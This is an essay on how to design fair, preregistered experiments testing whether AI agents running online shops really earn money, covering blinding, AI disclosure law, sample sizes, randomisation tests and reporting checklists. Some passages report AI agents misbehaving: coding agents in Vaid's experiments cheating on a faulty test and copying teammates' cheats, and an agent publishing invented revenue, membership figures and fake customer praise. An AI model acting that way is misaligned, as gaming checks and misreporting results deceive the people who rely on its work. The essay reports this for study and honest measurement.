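An operator who knows which shop his agent runs may answer its customers more warmly or repair its payment page sooner. To prevent this, a friend could set up both shops and label them A and B, so that the operator promotes and maintains them without knowing which one his agent runs. This is called blinding, and it is hard to maintain if he recognises his agent's style. If a single link splits visitors between the shops, he can't write a better post for one of them, so most of the remaining risk comes from what he does afterwards. He can reduce that risk without a friend's help by making it a rule to offer each shop any repair he makes to the other.

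A bigger problem is that sales can change when customers learn that AI is involved. Kickstarter has required creators to disclose their use of AI since August 2023. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compares projects that used AI with other projects before and after the rule, and estimates that disclosure reduced the money raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. Tannenbaum cites an earlier experiment on loan renewals in which purchases fell by more than 79.7% when a chatbot identified itself at the start of the conversation.

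Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 with one, but nearly everyone had realised it was a chatbot even without the label. When people also read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. An operator who announces that his agent is trying to earn $750 is disclosing a similar kind of intent, although the study measured political opinions, not purchases.

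The label may increase sales among fans of AI agents, as it probably did for Earendel. Since nobody can predict whether the label will raise or lower sales, both shops should have the same one.

Hiding the AI from customers in both shops would also make them equal, but the law limits this. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots and agents in the European Union have had to ensure that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An operator who assembles an agent and runs it under his own name may count as a provider. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty applies only to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, so it would cover an agent that answers customers' emails but probably not one that only writes product pages. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

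California's rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

Deception can be wrong even when it is legal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written messages on a debating forum without telling its members. Critics objected that nobody had consented, and the lead researcher received a warning. Branch and colleagues also didn't tell their followers about their experiment, but that was all they hid. The scientists wrote the tweets themselves and recommended real papers, so hardly anyone would have felt deceived.

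An operator can give every visitor the same information without deceiving anyone. His post could explain that an AI agent runs one shop and a simple script runs the other, and that the link opens one at random. Or he could replace the script with an older, weaker AI model, so that "an AI agent runs this shop" is true of both. The story is then equally attractive whichever shop a visitor sees.

### How many visitors the comparison needs

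Suppose 1% of visitors buy from the substitute and 2% buy from the agent. The number of visitors each shop needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two conversion rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 visitors per shop. Smaller differences need far more:

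| Substitute's rate | Agent's rate | Visitors per shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 420 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.25% | 28,000 |

The 2,300 visitors would produce about 46 sales for the agent and 23 for the substitute. When conversion rates are low, detecting a doubling takes about 70 sales in total, whatever the exact rate, though a lower rate means more visitors are needed to produce them. Earendel had 26 paying customers. If 26 sales had come from equal numbers of visitors to an agent and a substitute, the split would have had to be at least 19 to 7 to be statistically significant.

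Most hobbyists can't attract 4,600 visitors with a few posts. In the experiment by Branch and colleagues, tweets from accounts that mostly had more than 10,000 followers brought an average of 18 clicks each. At that rate, the operator would need about 250 tweets. About 0.6% of the views of those tweets led to a click. With the same share, a Reddit post with 200,000 views would bring about 1,200 visitors, enough to detect a fourfold difference but not a doubling.

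An operator with a small audience can measure something more common than sales, such as downloads of a free sample. If 10% of the substitute's visitors download the sample and 20% of the agent's do, about 200 visitors per shop are enough to detect the difference. A download is weaker evidence than a payment, but a clear difference in downloads is more informative than three sales against one.

### Several products per agent

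With 2,300 visitors per shop, the operator can tell whether one shop sells better than the other. He still won't know whether the agent is better than the substitute in general, because the agent may have chosen a good product by luck. More visitors can't fix this, because they only make the comparison between the same two shops more precise.

Agents' results vary even when their environment stays the same. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores each model on its average final balance across five runs of the same simulated vending business. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, but the margins were $2,094 and $1,181, so a single run of each could easily have reversed their order.

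An operator can instead have the agent and the substitute each make five products, pair them up, and put each pair behind its own split link. If the two were equally good, the agent would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of winning all five pairs. Someone should decide the pairings before the experiment. Each product should also start from fresh instructions, because otherwise the agent's five products may be versions of the same idea.

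### Designs for a single shop

Many operators have only one agent and one shop and don't want to build another. Doctors have a similar problem when they want to know whether a drug works for a particular patient. In an N-of-1 trial, one patient alternates between the drug and a placebo or another treatment. *Exploring human biology with N-of-1 clinical trials* notes that such trials can use blinding and randomize the order of treatments, much as larger trials do.

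A reversal design switches the treatment on and off more than once. A single rise in sales after an operator starts promoting could be due to a holiday, but a holiday is a poor explanation if sales fall when the promotion stops and rise again when it restarts. Researchers sometimes count an effect as replicated if it appears in at least 75% of the comparisons, according to *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments*. With two or three comparisons, the effect must appear in all of them to meet that threshold.

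Companies use the name switchback for an experiment that switches between conditions at random. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a taxi app that chooses between two fares at random for each block of 1,000 ride requests. After 20,000 requests the company has made only 20 random choices, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that precision depends on the number of choices. Likewise, an operator who turns his promotion on or off each week for 12 weeks has only 12 weeks to compare, even if a million people visit.

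### Twelve weeks of promotion, worked through

Suppose an agent runs a shop for 12 weeks and the operator draws six of them at random for promotion. There are 924 ways to choose six weeks from 12. He posts on the Monday of each chosen week and keeps quiet in the others. These figures are invented:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
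| Promoted | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sales | 4 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The promoted weeks average 10 sales and the others 4, a difference of six. A randomisation test measures how likely a difference at least this large would be by chance. If promotion had no effect, each week's sales would have been the same whichever weeks the operator had drawn, so he can recalculate the difference for all 924 possible schedules. Only two give a difference of six or more, the real one and one that swaps week 12 for week 4. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/924, or about 0.002. The smallest possible p-value in this design is 1/924, or about 0.001, which he would have obtained if the promoted weeks had been the six with the most sales.

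The test needs no assumptions about how sales usually vary, but the operator must have drawn the schedule at random from a list he fixed beforehand. Otherwise, according to *Power of a randomization test*, the p-value can't be trusted.

Some of the 924 schedules are bad. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* gives the example of a random order that puts all the sessions of one treatment before all those of the other. If the operator drew weeks 1 to 6 for promotion, he couldn't tell the effect of promotion from a gradual rise or fall in the shop's customers. He could avoid this by drawing one promotion week from each successive pair of weeks, which leaves 64 possible schedules.

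The schedule in the table happens to have one promoted week in each pair, and the promoted week always has more sales. If the operator had drawn this schedule from the shorter list, the p-value would be 1/64, or about 0.016. The p-value therefore depends on which other schedules he could have drawn, even when the sales are the same. An operator who draws again because he dislikes a schedule has changed the list, and if he doesn't report the redraw, the change goes unrecorded.

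Branch and colleagues ran the same kind of test on papers published together. Each month, each scientist received five new papers from one journal, tweeted about one chosen at random and left the other four alone. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one between tweeted and untweeted papers, a computer repeated the comparison 100,000 times, each time treating a randomly picked paper from each set of five as the tweeted one. In the journals with download data, tweeted papers had 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the tweet. After three years, their citations were only 7 to 12% higher, which could easily have been chance.

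An operator with ten similar products could split them into two sets of five and promote one product, chosen at random, in each set. If promotion had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 25 chance that the promoted product sold best in both sets.

### Carry-over and washout

Promotion can affect sales after it stops, which researchers call carry-over. In the table, the three unpromoted weeks that directly follow a promoted week average five sales, while the other three unpromoted weeks average three sales. Six weeks are too few to prove anything, but late buyers would produce this pattern. Their purchases inflate sales in unpromoted weeks, so the operator would underestimate the effect of his posts.

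Doctors deal with carry-over by leaving a washout period between treatments, long enough for the first drug to leave the body. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* describes an alternative called analytic washout, in which researchers switch treatments without a break but ignore the first measurements after each switch. An operator could ignore the data from Monday to Wednesday of every week. But he would have to guess how long the carry-over lasts, and a single trial has too few switches to check that guess well. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* therefore recommends proper washout periods over adjusting the results afterwards.

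A week between posts is probably long enough for most direct clicks to come in. In the Twitter experiment, daily downloads of tweeted papers were 2.6 times those of the others on the second day and 1.6 times on the third. But tweeted papers also had 64% more tweets about them than the others after 30 days, and 105% more after three years. No washout period will remove new followers, who can also stay for years.

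Announcing a promotion in advance can cause the opposite problem. If the operator says on Friday that he will post a discount on Monday, some customers will wait for it, and sales in the quiet week will fall. He should therefore keep the promotion schedule private.

### Swapping the agent

The six extra sales a week are the effect of promotion, not of the agent. The quiet weeks supply one missing cell of the two-by-two table, the agent without promotion. To measure the agent's effect, the operator also has to replace the agent.

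Replacing the agent with a substitute every other week, a design called a switchback, rarely isolates the agent's effect. The agent's product, website and search rankings remain after it is replaced, so the substitute would be selling the agent's work. A switchback suits only decisions with little lasting effect, such as how to answer today's customers.

Staggered starts are better for work with lasting effects. In this design, called a multiple baseline, the treatment begins at a different time in each of several cases and then continues. If Skyfall AI had handed each of its three businesses to its agents in a week drawn at random from five, there would have been 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, possible combinations of start weeks. If the rises in the three businesses had matched the actual combination more closely than any other, the p-value would have been 1/125, or 0.008. News coverage or a holiday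 would be an unlikely explanation for three rises on three random dates. The company would still have had to avoid making announcements at the handovers, because otherwise publicity would have started at the same time as the agents.

An operator can also keep both shops open for 12 weeks and post the split link in only six of those weeks, chosen at random. Each shop then has weeks with promotion and weeks without it, which fills all four cells of the table.

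### The cheapest useful version

For a hobbyist who was going to post about his agent anyway, the simplest useful experiment is to share one link that randomly splits visitors between the agent's shop and a template shop. This takes an evening to set up and diverts some visitors from the agent's shop. Both shops should hide their sales counters so that early luck doesn't attract more buyers. The operator then compares sales per visitor sent to each shop. If he can't build a second shop, he can at least choose at random which weeks to promote the agent, which requires only patience.

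The controls below are in order of how much they help someone who wants to credit the agent with its sales.

| Control | What it provides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain substitute, same link and AI label | Removes the operator's audience and the AI story as explanations | A second shop and some of the visitors |
| Several products per arm | Shows whether the agent's success was more than one lucky product | Several times the work |
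| Blinded promoter | Prevents favouritism after the launch | A second person |
| Promotion in random weeks | Measures what promotion adds, but not what the agent adds | Twelve weeks, half of them quiet |
| No promotion | Shows whether the agent can find customers alone | Most of the visitors |

The order depends on the claim. Someone who says that his agent can build an audience from nothing should begin with the bottom row.

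### Realism

An operator may object that these controls remove what made the demonstration interesting, which was an agent acting freely in the real world with real money. Some of them do. Few founders would agree not to mention their company for three months, and an agent that has to follow a fixed posting schedule can't respond to events.

The split link changes the demonstration very little, mainly by sending some visitors to another shop. Customers are still strangers spending their own money, and the agent still chooses the product, sets the price and deals with complaints. The agent can also look for its own customers, as long as the operator counts them separately from those who arrive through the link.

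That does lower the headline figure, and Earendel might not have earned its $750 if half the operator's readers had gone elsewhere. But the split doesn't have to be equal. If 80% of visitors go to the agent's shop, the agent keeps most of its customers, and detecting the difference between 2% and 1% takes about 5,800 visitors in total instead of 4,600.

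## Preregistration and reporting

Even after a fair comparison, an operator can mislead his readers by choosing what to report. Suppose his agent's shop and a template shop are equally good. He compares their sales, profit, downloads, returning visitors and newsletter sign-ups, then writes about whichever difference looks impressive. If the five measures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would show a significant difference would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, instead of the usual 5%. (Sales and profit tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower.)

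Preregistration prevents this. Before the run, the operator writes down the question, outcomes, stopping point and analysis, and files the plan somewhere that records the date and keeps the text unchanged.

A fixed stopping point matters as much as a fixed metric. If an operator plans to test for a difference ten times, at equal intervals of visitors, and stops as soon as he finds one, he has about a 19% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Nearly all of Earendel's revenue came on the last two days, so whether it succeeded depended on the end date. The operator should also decide beforehand which payments to exclude. For example, people could argue either way about counting all of the $185 that one buyer paid Earendel.

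A registered plan doesn't remove confounding. Earendel's operator could have registered the prediction that his agent would earn $750 in seven days while he posted about it on Reddit. The prediction would have come true, but we still wouldn't know how much a plain substitute would have sold after the same post.

Preregistration alone doesn't stop selective reporting. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, give the example of a laboratory that registers every experiment and gets one positive result in 20. That result could easily be chance, and readers can judge it only if the laboratory also reports the other 19.

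### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later.

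All the later trials had registered before publication, which meant naming their main outcome in advance, while none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, not far below the 57% of the earlier period.

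Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the decline. The later trials were no more likely to test a drug against an effective rival, which would have made a benefit harder to show. But ordinary heart care had improved, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study can't show that registration caused the decline. Similarly, an operator who always promotes his agent can't separate the agent's effect from that of the promotion.

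Evidence from psychology is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compares preregistered studies with similar unregistered ones and finds that the preregistered studies had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects. They had larger samples, though, and more of them included an advance calculation of the required sample size. Larger samples detect real effects more often, so the share of positive results could have stayed the same even if fewer of them were false.

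Parapsychology is a useful test of preregistration because most scientists believe the field has no real effects to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe an early system in which parapsychologists submitted their plans before collecting data. Reports of these studies contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles in the field.

### Can a plan make up for a weak theory?

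Nosek and colleagues base their case for preregistration on the difference between predicting a result and explaining it afterwards. People who know how something turned out tend to believe they expected it, and a researcher can honestly misremember what a study was for. An operator whose agent made one sale in a month may come to believe that a first sale was always the goal.

Researchers can change a preregistered plan if they report the changes. Nosek and colleagues imagine a scientist who planned to test 100 babies, could recruit only 60, and hadn't decided what to do with those who fell asleep. If she reports this, readers can still tell which decisions she made before she had the data.

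A plan also helps readers notice what a report leaves out, though it does not always prevent selective reporting. Nosek and colleagues cite a check of published papers against their registered plans, in which 40% of the papers omitted at least one experimental condition and 70% omitted at least one outcome.

The main objection to preregistration is that it can't improve a badly conceived study. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi and colleagues, 2020) argues that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistics and the theory, and that registration does little to strengthen that link. *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi's later reply to a critic, adds that researchers' preferences influence the question and the design before there is anything to register. An operator who is fond of his agent could register a comparison with a very bad shop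 and follow the plan exactly.

Donkin and Szollosi also argue that it doesn't matter when someone thought of an explanation. If the explanation has consequences beyond the result it was meant to explain, researchers can use existing data to test them. Suppose an operator decides after the run that his agent sold well because it had found an unmet need. Then the buyers should include people who had never heard of the experiment, and he could check this by asking buyers whether they had.

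Some supporters of registration accept much of this. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in its response to Szollosi and colleagues, agrees that a weak theory remains weak after a transparent test. It adds that strong theories may need registration less, because they are hard to adjust to fit the results. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommends registration for developing hypotheses, planning data collection and explaining one's work to others. It says registration doesn't directly turn bad science into good science, but calls making bad science harder to do a valuable indirect benefit.

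The weakness of the theory is a reason to preregister agent demonstrations. No theory predicts how much a capable agent should earn in a week, so its operator can credit its ability if it earns a lot and blame a login page or a crowded market if it earns nothing. Naming a result that would count as failure leaves him less room to explain the outcome afterward. But the objection about design still stands, so an operator should choose a fair comparison before registering anything.

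### Seventeen registered experiments with agents

Researchers already preregister experiments on AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments (20,111 agent sessions) on whether coding agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent received instructions not to cheat and a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

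Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, the sample size, the main outcome and the analysis code. Each plan also predicted a range for the result, which is easier to prove wrong than a prediction that one group will cheat more. Vaid dated and explained any later changes.

Vaid also followed up a surprising result with another registered experiment. Only 7% of agents working alone had cheated, but 33% of those in teams had cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid suspected that the cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the new experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

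Vaid kept the plans in the project's own repository and will release them only when the article is published, so until then readers have to take Vaid's word for what the plans contained and when they were written. An independent registry would avoid this problem.

These experiments are strong mostly because of their design. In one comparison, Vaid showed two groups of agents the same accepted cheat, but for one group added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying was 96% without the line and 68% with it. Registration makes it harder to suspect that Vaid picked this comparison from dozens of others, but the line's effect could not have been measured without a second group.

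### A one-page registration

An operator could write a one-page registration for a trial of whether an agent earns money. The example below uses pairs of shops behind a split link, with invented dates and budgets.

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given the same readers, the agent's shops make more profit than template shops. |
| Agent | Claude Fable 5.2 in OpenClaw. The attached file gives the exact versions and full instructions, which stay the same throughout. The agent starts afresh for each product. |
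| Comparison | A friend spends an hour on each rival product and sells it through a popular template. |
| Number of runs | Eight pairs of shops, matched at random before the first post. |
| Permitted interventions | Opening accounts, passing identity checks and solving CAPTCHAs. No advice, editing or choosing between drafts. If the operator breaks this rule, the agent loses that pair. |
| Promotion rule | One post per pair, on eight consecutive Mondays from 11 January 2027. Every post uses the attached wording and a link that splits visitors equally at random. Nobody involved promotes the shops in any other way, and neither does the agent. |
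| Main outcome | Each shop's sales to visitors from the link, minus refunds, fees, computing and all other spending. The agent may use at most $25 of computing per product. |
| Exclusions | Purchases by the operator, the friend, their families or the agent. |
| End date | Each pair closes 14 days after its post, whatever it has sold. The last closes on 15 March 2027. |
| Analysis | Count the pairs in which the agent's shop made more profit. A tie counts against the agent. |
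| Failure | The agent wins six pairs or fewer, or its eight shops lose money in total. |

If the agent and the friend were equally likely to win each pair, the agent would have a 9/256, or 3.5%, chance of winning at least seven of the eight. Five pairs would be less work, but the agent would have to win all of them. An agent that wins 90% of pairs in the long run would pass that test only 59% of the time, compared with 81% with eight pairs.

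The operator should also estimate how many visitors he needs. Suppose every product costs $29, and 2% of visitors buy from the agent while 1% buy from the friend. With 300 visitors per shop, the agent would win about 80% of pairs and pass the whole test only half the time. With 600 per shop, it would win about 90% of pairs, but the trial would need 9,600 visitors in total. An operator who expects far fewer can still run the trial if he states in the plan that it will probably fail to detect a real advantage.

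If the operator counts costs, the agent could fail even when it sells more than the friend. The operator could register sales before costs are deducted as a second outcome, to distinguish an agent that sells badly from one that sells well but costs too much to run.

The plan also needs a rule for technical faults, like those in Bottleneck Labs' trial of GutCheck. The rule could be that if either shop is offline for more than a day, both close and the operator repeats the pair. Without such a rule, he would have to decide how to handle a fault after seeing which shop was ahead. A dry run before registration would reveal some of these faults while he can still change the plan.

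### When the target is an advertisement

Medical researchers can usually publish their plans without affecting the results. But an operator who announces that his agent will try to earn $10,000 in 60 days is already promoting it, because the target gives people a story to follow and a reason to help.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an experiment with that target. An AI agent called Tally has $100 to spend and keeps a public log. It sells a $39 playbook about the system it runs on, which comes with weekly notes on the experiment until day 60. According to the sales page, the $39 also "backs an experiment that reports its results honestly". Tally would need to sell 257 copies to reach the target, and some buyers might be paying to see it succeed.

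By the evening of the second day, Tally had 24 visitors, two followers on Bluesky and no sales, so the announcement had brought in hardly anyone. Tally writes its own social media posts, but a human set up the business and probably also chose the target and the public format. If the experiment becomes popular, its sales won't show how much of the money came from Tally's decisions and how much from the appeal of the challenge.

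The announcement has some of the benefits of registration. Tally can't quietly extend the deadline or count followers instead of dollars. According to the log, Tally has also written down alternatives to consider on day 14 if the playbook doesn't sell. Publishing them before then would let readers check whether Tally kept to them, but it would also give readers another reason to keep following the experiment.

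An operator can preregister a demonstration without making the plan public right away. On the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where researchers register studies, nobody can edit or delete a registration, and its owner can keep it private for up to four years, according to the site's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*. EGAP's *Submission help guide* (2021), written for political scientists, explains how to choose the date when it becomes public. *Preregistration*, a guide for researchers, recommends such an embargo for field studies in which participants might otherwise discover the purpose. An agent's customers are such participants. The OSF stopped accepting new project workspaces on 16 November 2026, but Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* confirms that registration continues as before.

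An embargo also makes failures harder to hide, because the plan becomes public on the chosen date even if the operator no longer wants it to. He can withdraw it, but a basic record remains. AsPredicted, a simpler service, makes hiding failures easier. ZBW's *AsPredicted* explains that the service turns the answers to nine questions into a short, dated document but has no searchable directory. Nosek and colleagues point out that users can keep these documents private forever. An operator could therefore file 20 plans and show people only the one that worked.

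Sealing the plan prevents only the publicity that would come from announcing it. The operator also has to avoid posting about the target and hide any live revenue counter. The shop can still tell customers that an AI runs it, and the operator can publish the whole log when the trial ends. He loses the audience that would have followed the trial live, which is a real sacrifice if he was running it to gain followers.

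### A reporting checklist

Medicine and psychology already have standards for reporting studies of one person, and much of their advice applies to studies of one agent. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* provides a 26-item checklist for behavioural research, and CENT does the same for N-of-1 trials in medicine. According to *N-of-1 trials*, CENT calls for reporting the planned number and length of treatment periods, how outcomes were measured, how treatments were randomised, how carry-over was handled and any changes from the plan. *N-of-1 randomized trials for psychological and health behavior outcomes* adds the reason for studying a single case and enough detail for others to repeat the study. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* notes that SPENT, a companion guideline for writing the plan, matches CENT's wording wherever possible,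 which makes it easier to compare a report with its plan.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers running trials of agents state what ability they are measuring, record every intervention, study and publish the logs, watch for problems during the run, hold dry runs and report the cost. They suggest having a second AI watch the first, which might have revealed sooner that their own agent had invented a telephone number.

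These standards were not designed for results that depend on an audience, so a demonstration also needs a promotion log. For every post, interview or message to friends, the operator should record the time, the place, the link, who wrote it, whose idea it was, and how many people had seen it after a day and after a week. For Earendel, the Reddit post would be easy to enter, but the posts in "other communities" would have neither dates nor view counts.

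A promotion log can also support an operator's claim. Operation Talon's *I shipped 20 products in 9 days* calls the agent's first sale "completely organic", with no promotion, but also mentions 11 tweets in one night, each linking to a product. Talon had only two followers, so the tweets probably didn't lead to the sale. A log of the tweets' times, links and views would let readers check this.

The table below applies the full checklist to Rogue Agents' *Building in public with AI agents* (2026), the first progress report from a business with one human founder and a team of AI agents.

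| What to report | What the post contains |
|---|---|
| Claim and test of success | The question is whether the team can "build a real business from zero". No amount of revenue would settle it. |
| Number and length of runs | One run, with no end date. |
| Model, software and instructions | The agents' names and jobs only. It counts three agents but also mentions a fourth AI that coordinates them. |
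| Outcomes and their sources | No sign-ups and $0 in revenue by 15 October 2026. Nothing was for sale yet. |
| Comparison, randomisation and carry-over | No comparison. |
| Interventions | The founder approves anything that is hard to undo. There is no list of approvals. |
| Dry runs | A test on 14 October, after the website had opened, found that the welcome email never arrived. |
| Monitoring | No human check caught false figures before they went online. The team now searches for unfinished text before publishing. |
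| Logs | A summary written by one of the agents, without the underlying logs. |
| Changes and faults | Dated corrections, including a fault that blocked sign-ups from 18 to 20 October. |
| Costs | None. |
| Promotion log | The website and its blog, with no social media accounts. No visitor numbers. |

The most important part of the post is that an agent had filled the first version of the website with made-up results, including 847 members and $4,720 in monthly revenue, and with praise from three customers who didn't exist. Rogue Agents removed all this on 11 October and now requires a source for every number. Other operators who let an agent write its own progress reports should do the same and take sales figures directly from the payment service.

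The post openly reports zero revenue and no sign-ups, but these results provide very little evidence about the agents. Revenue had to be zero because there was nothing to buy. There may have been no sign-ups because visitors weren't interested or because nobody visited, and a visitor count would help distinguish the two.
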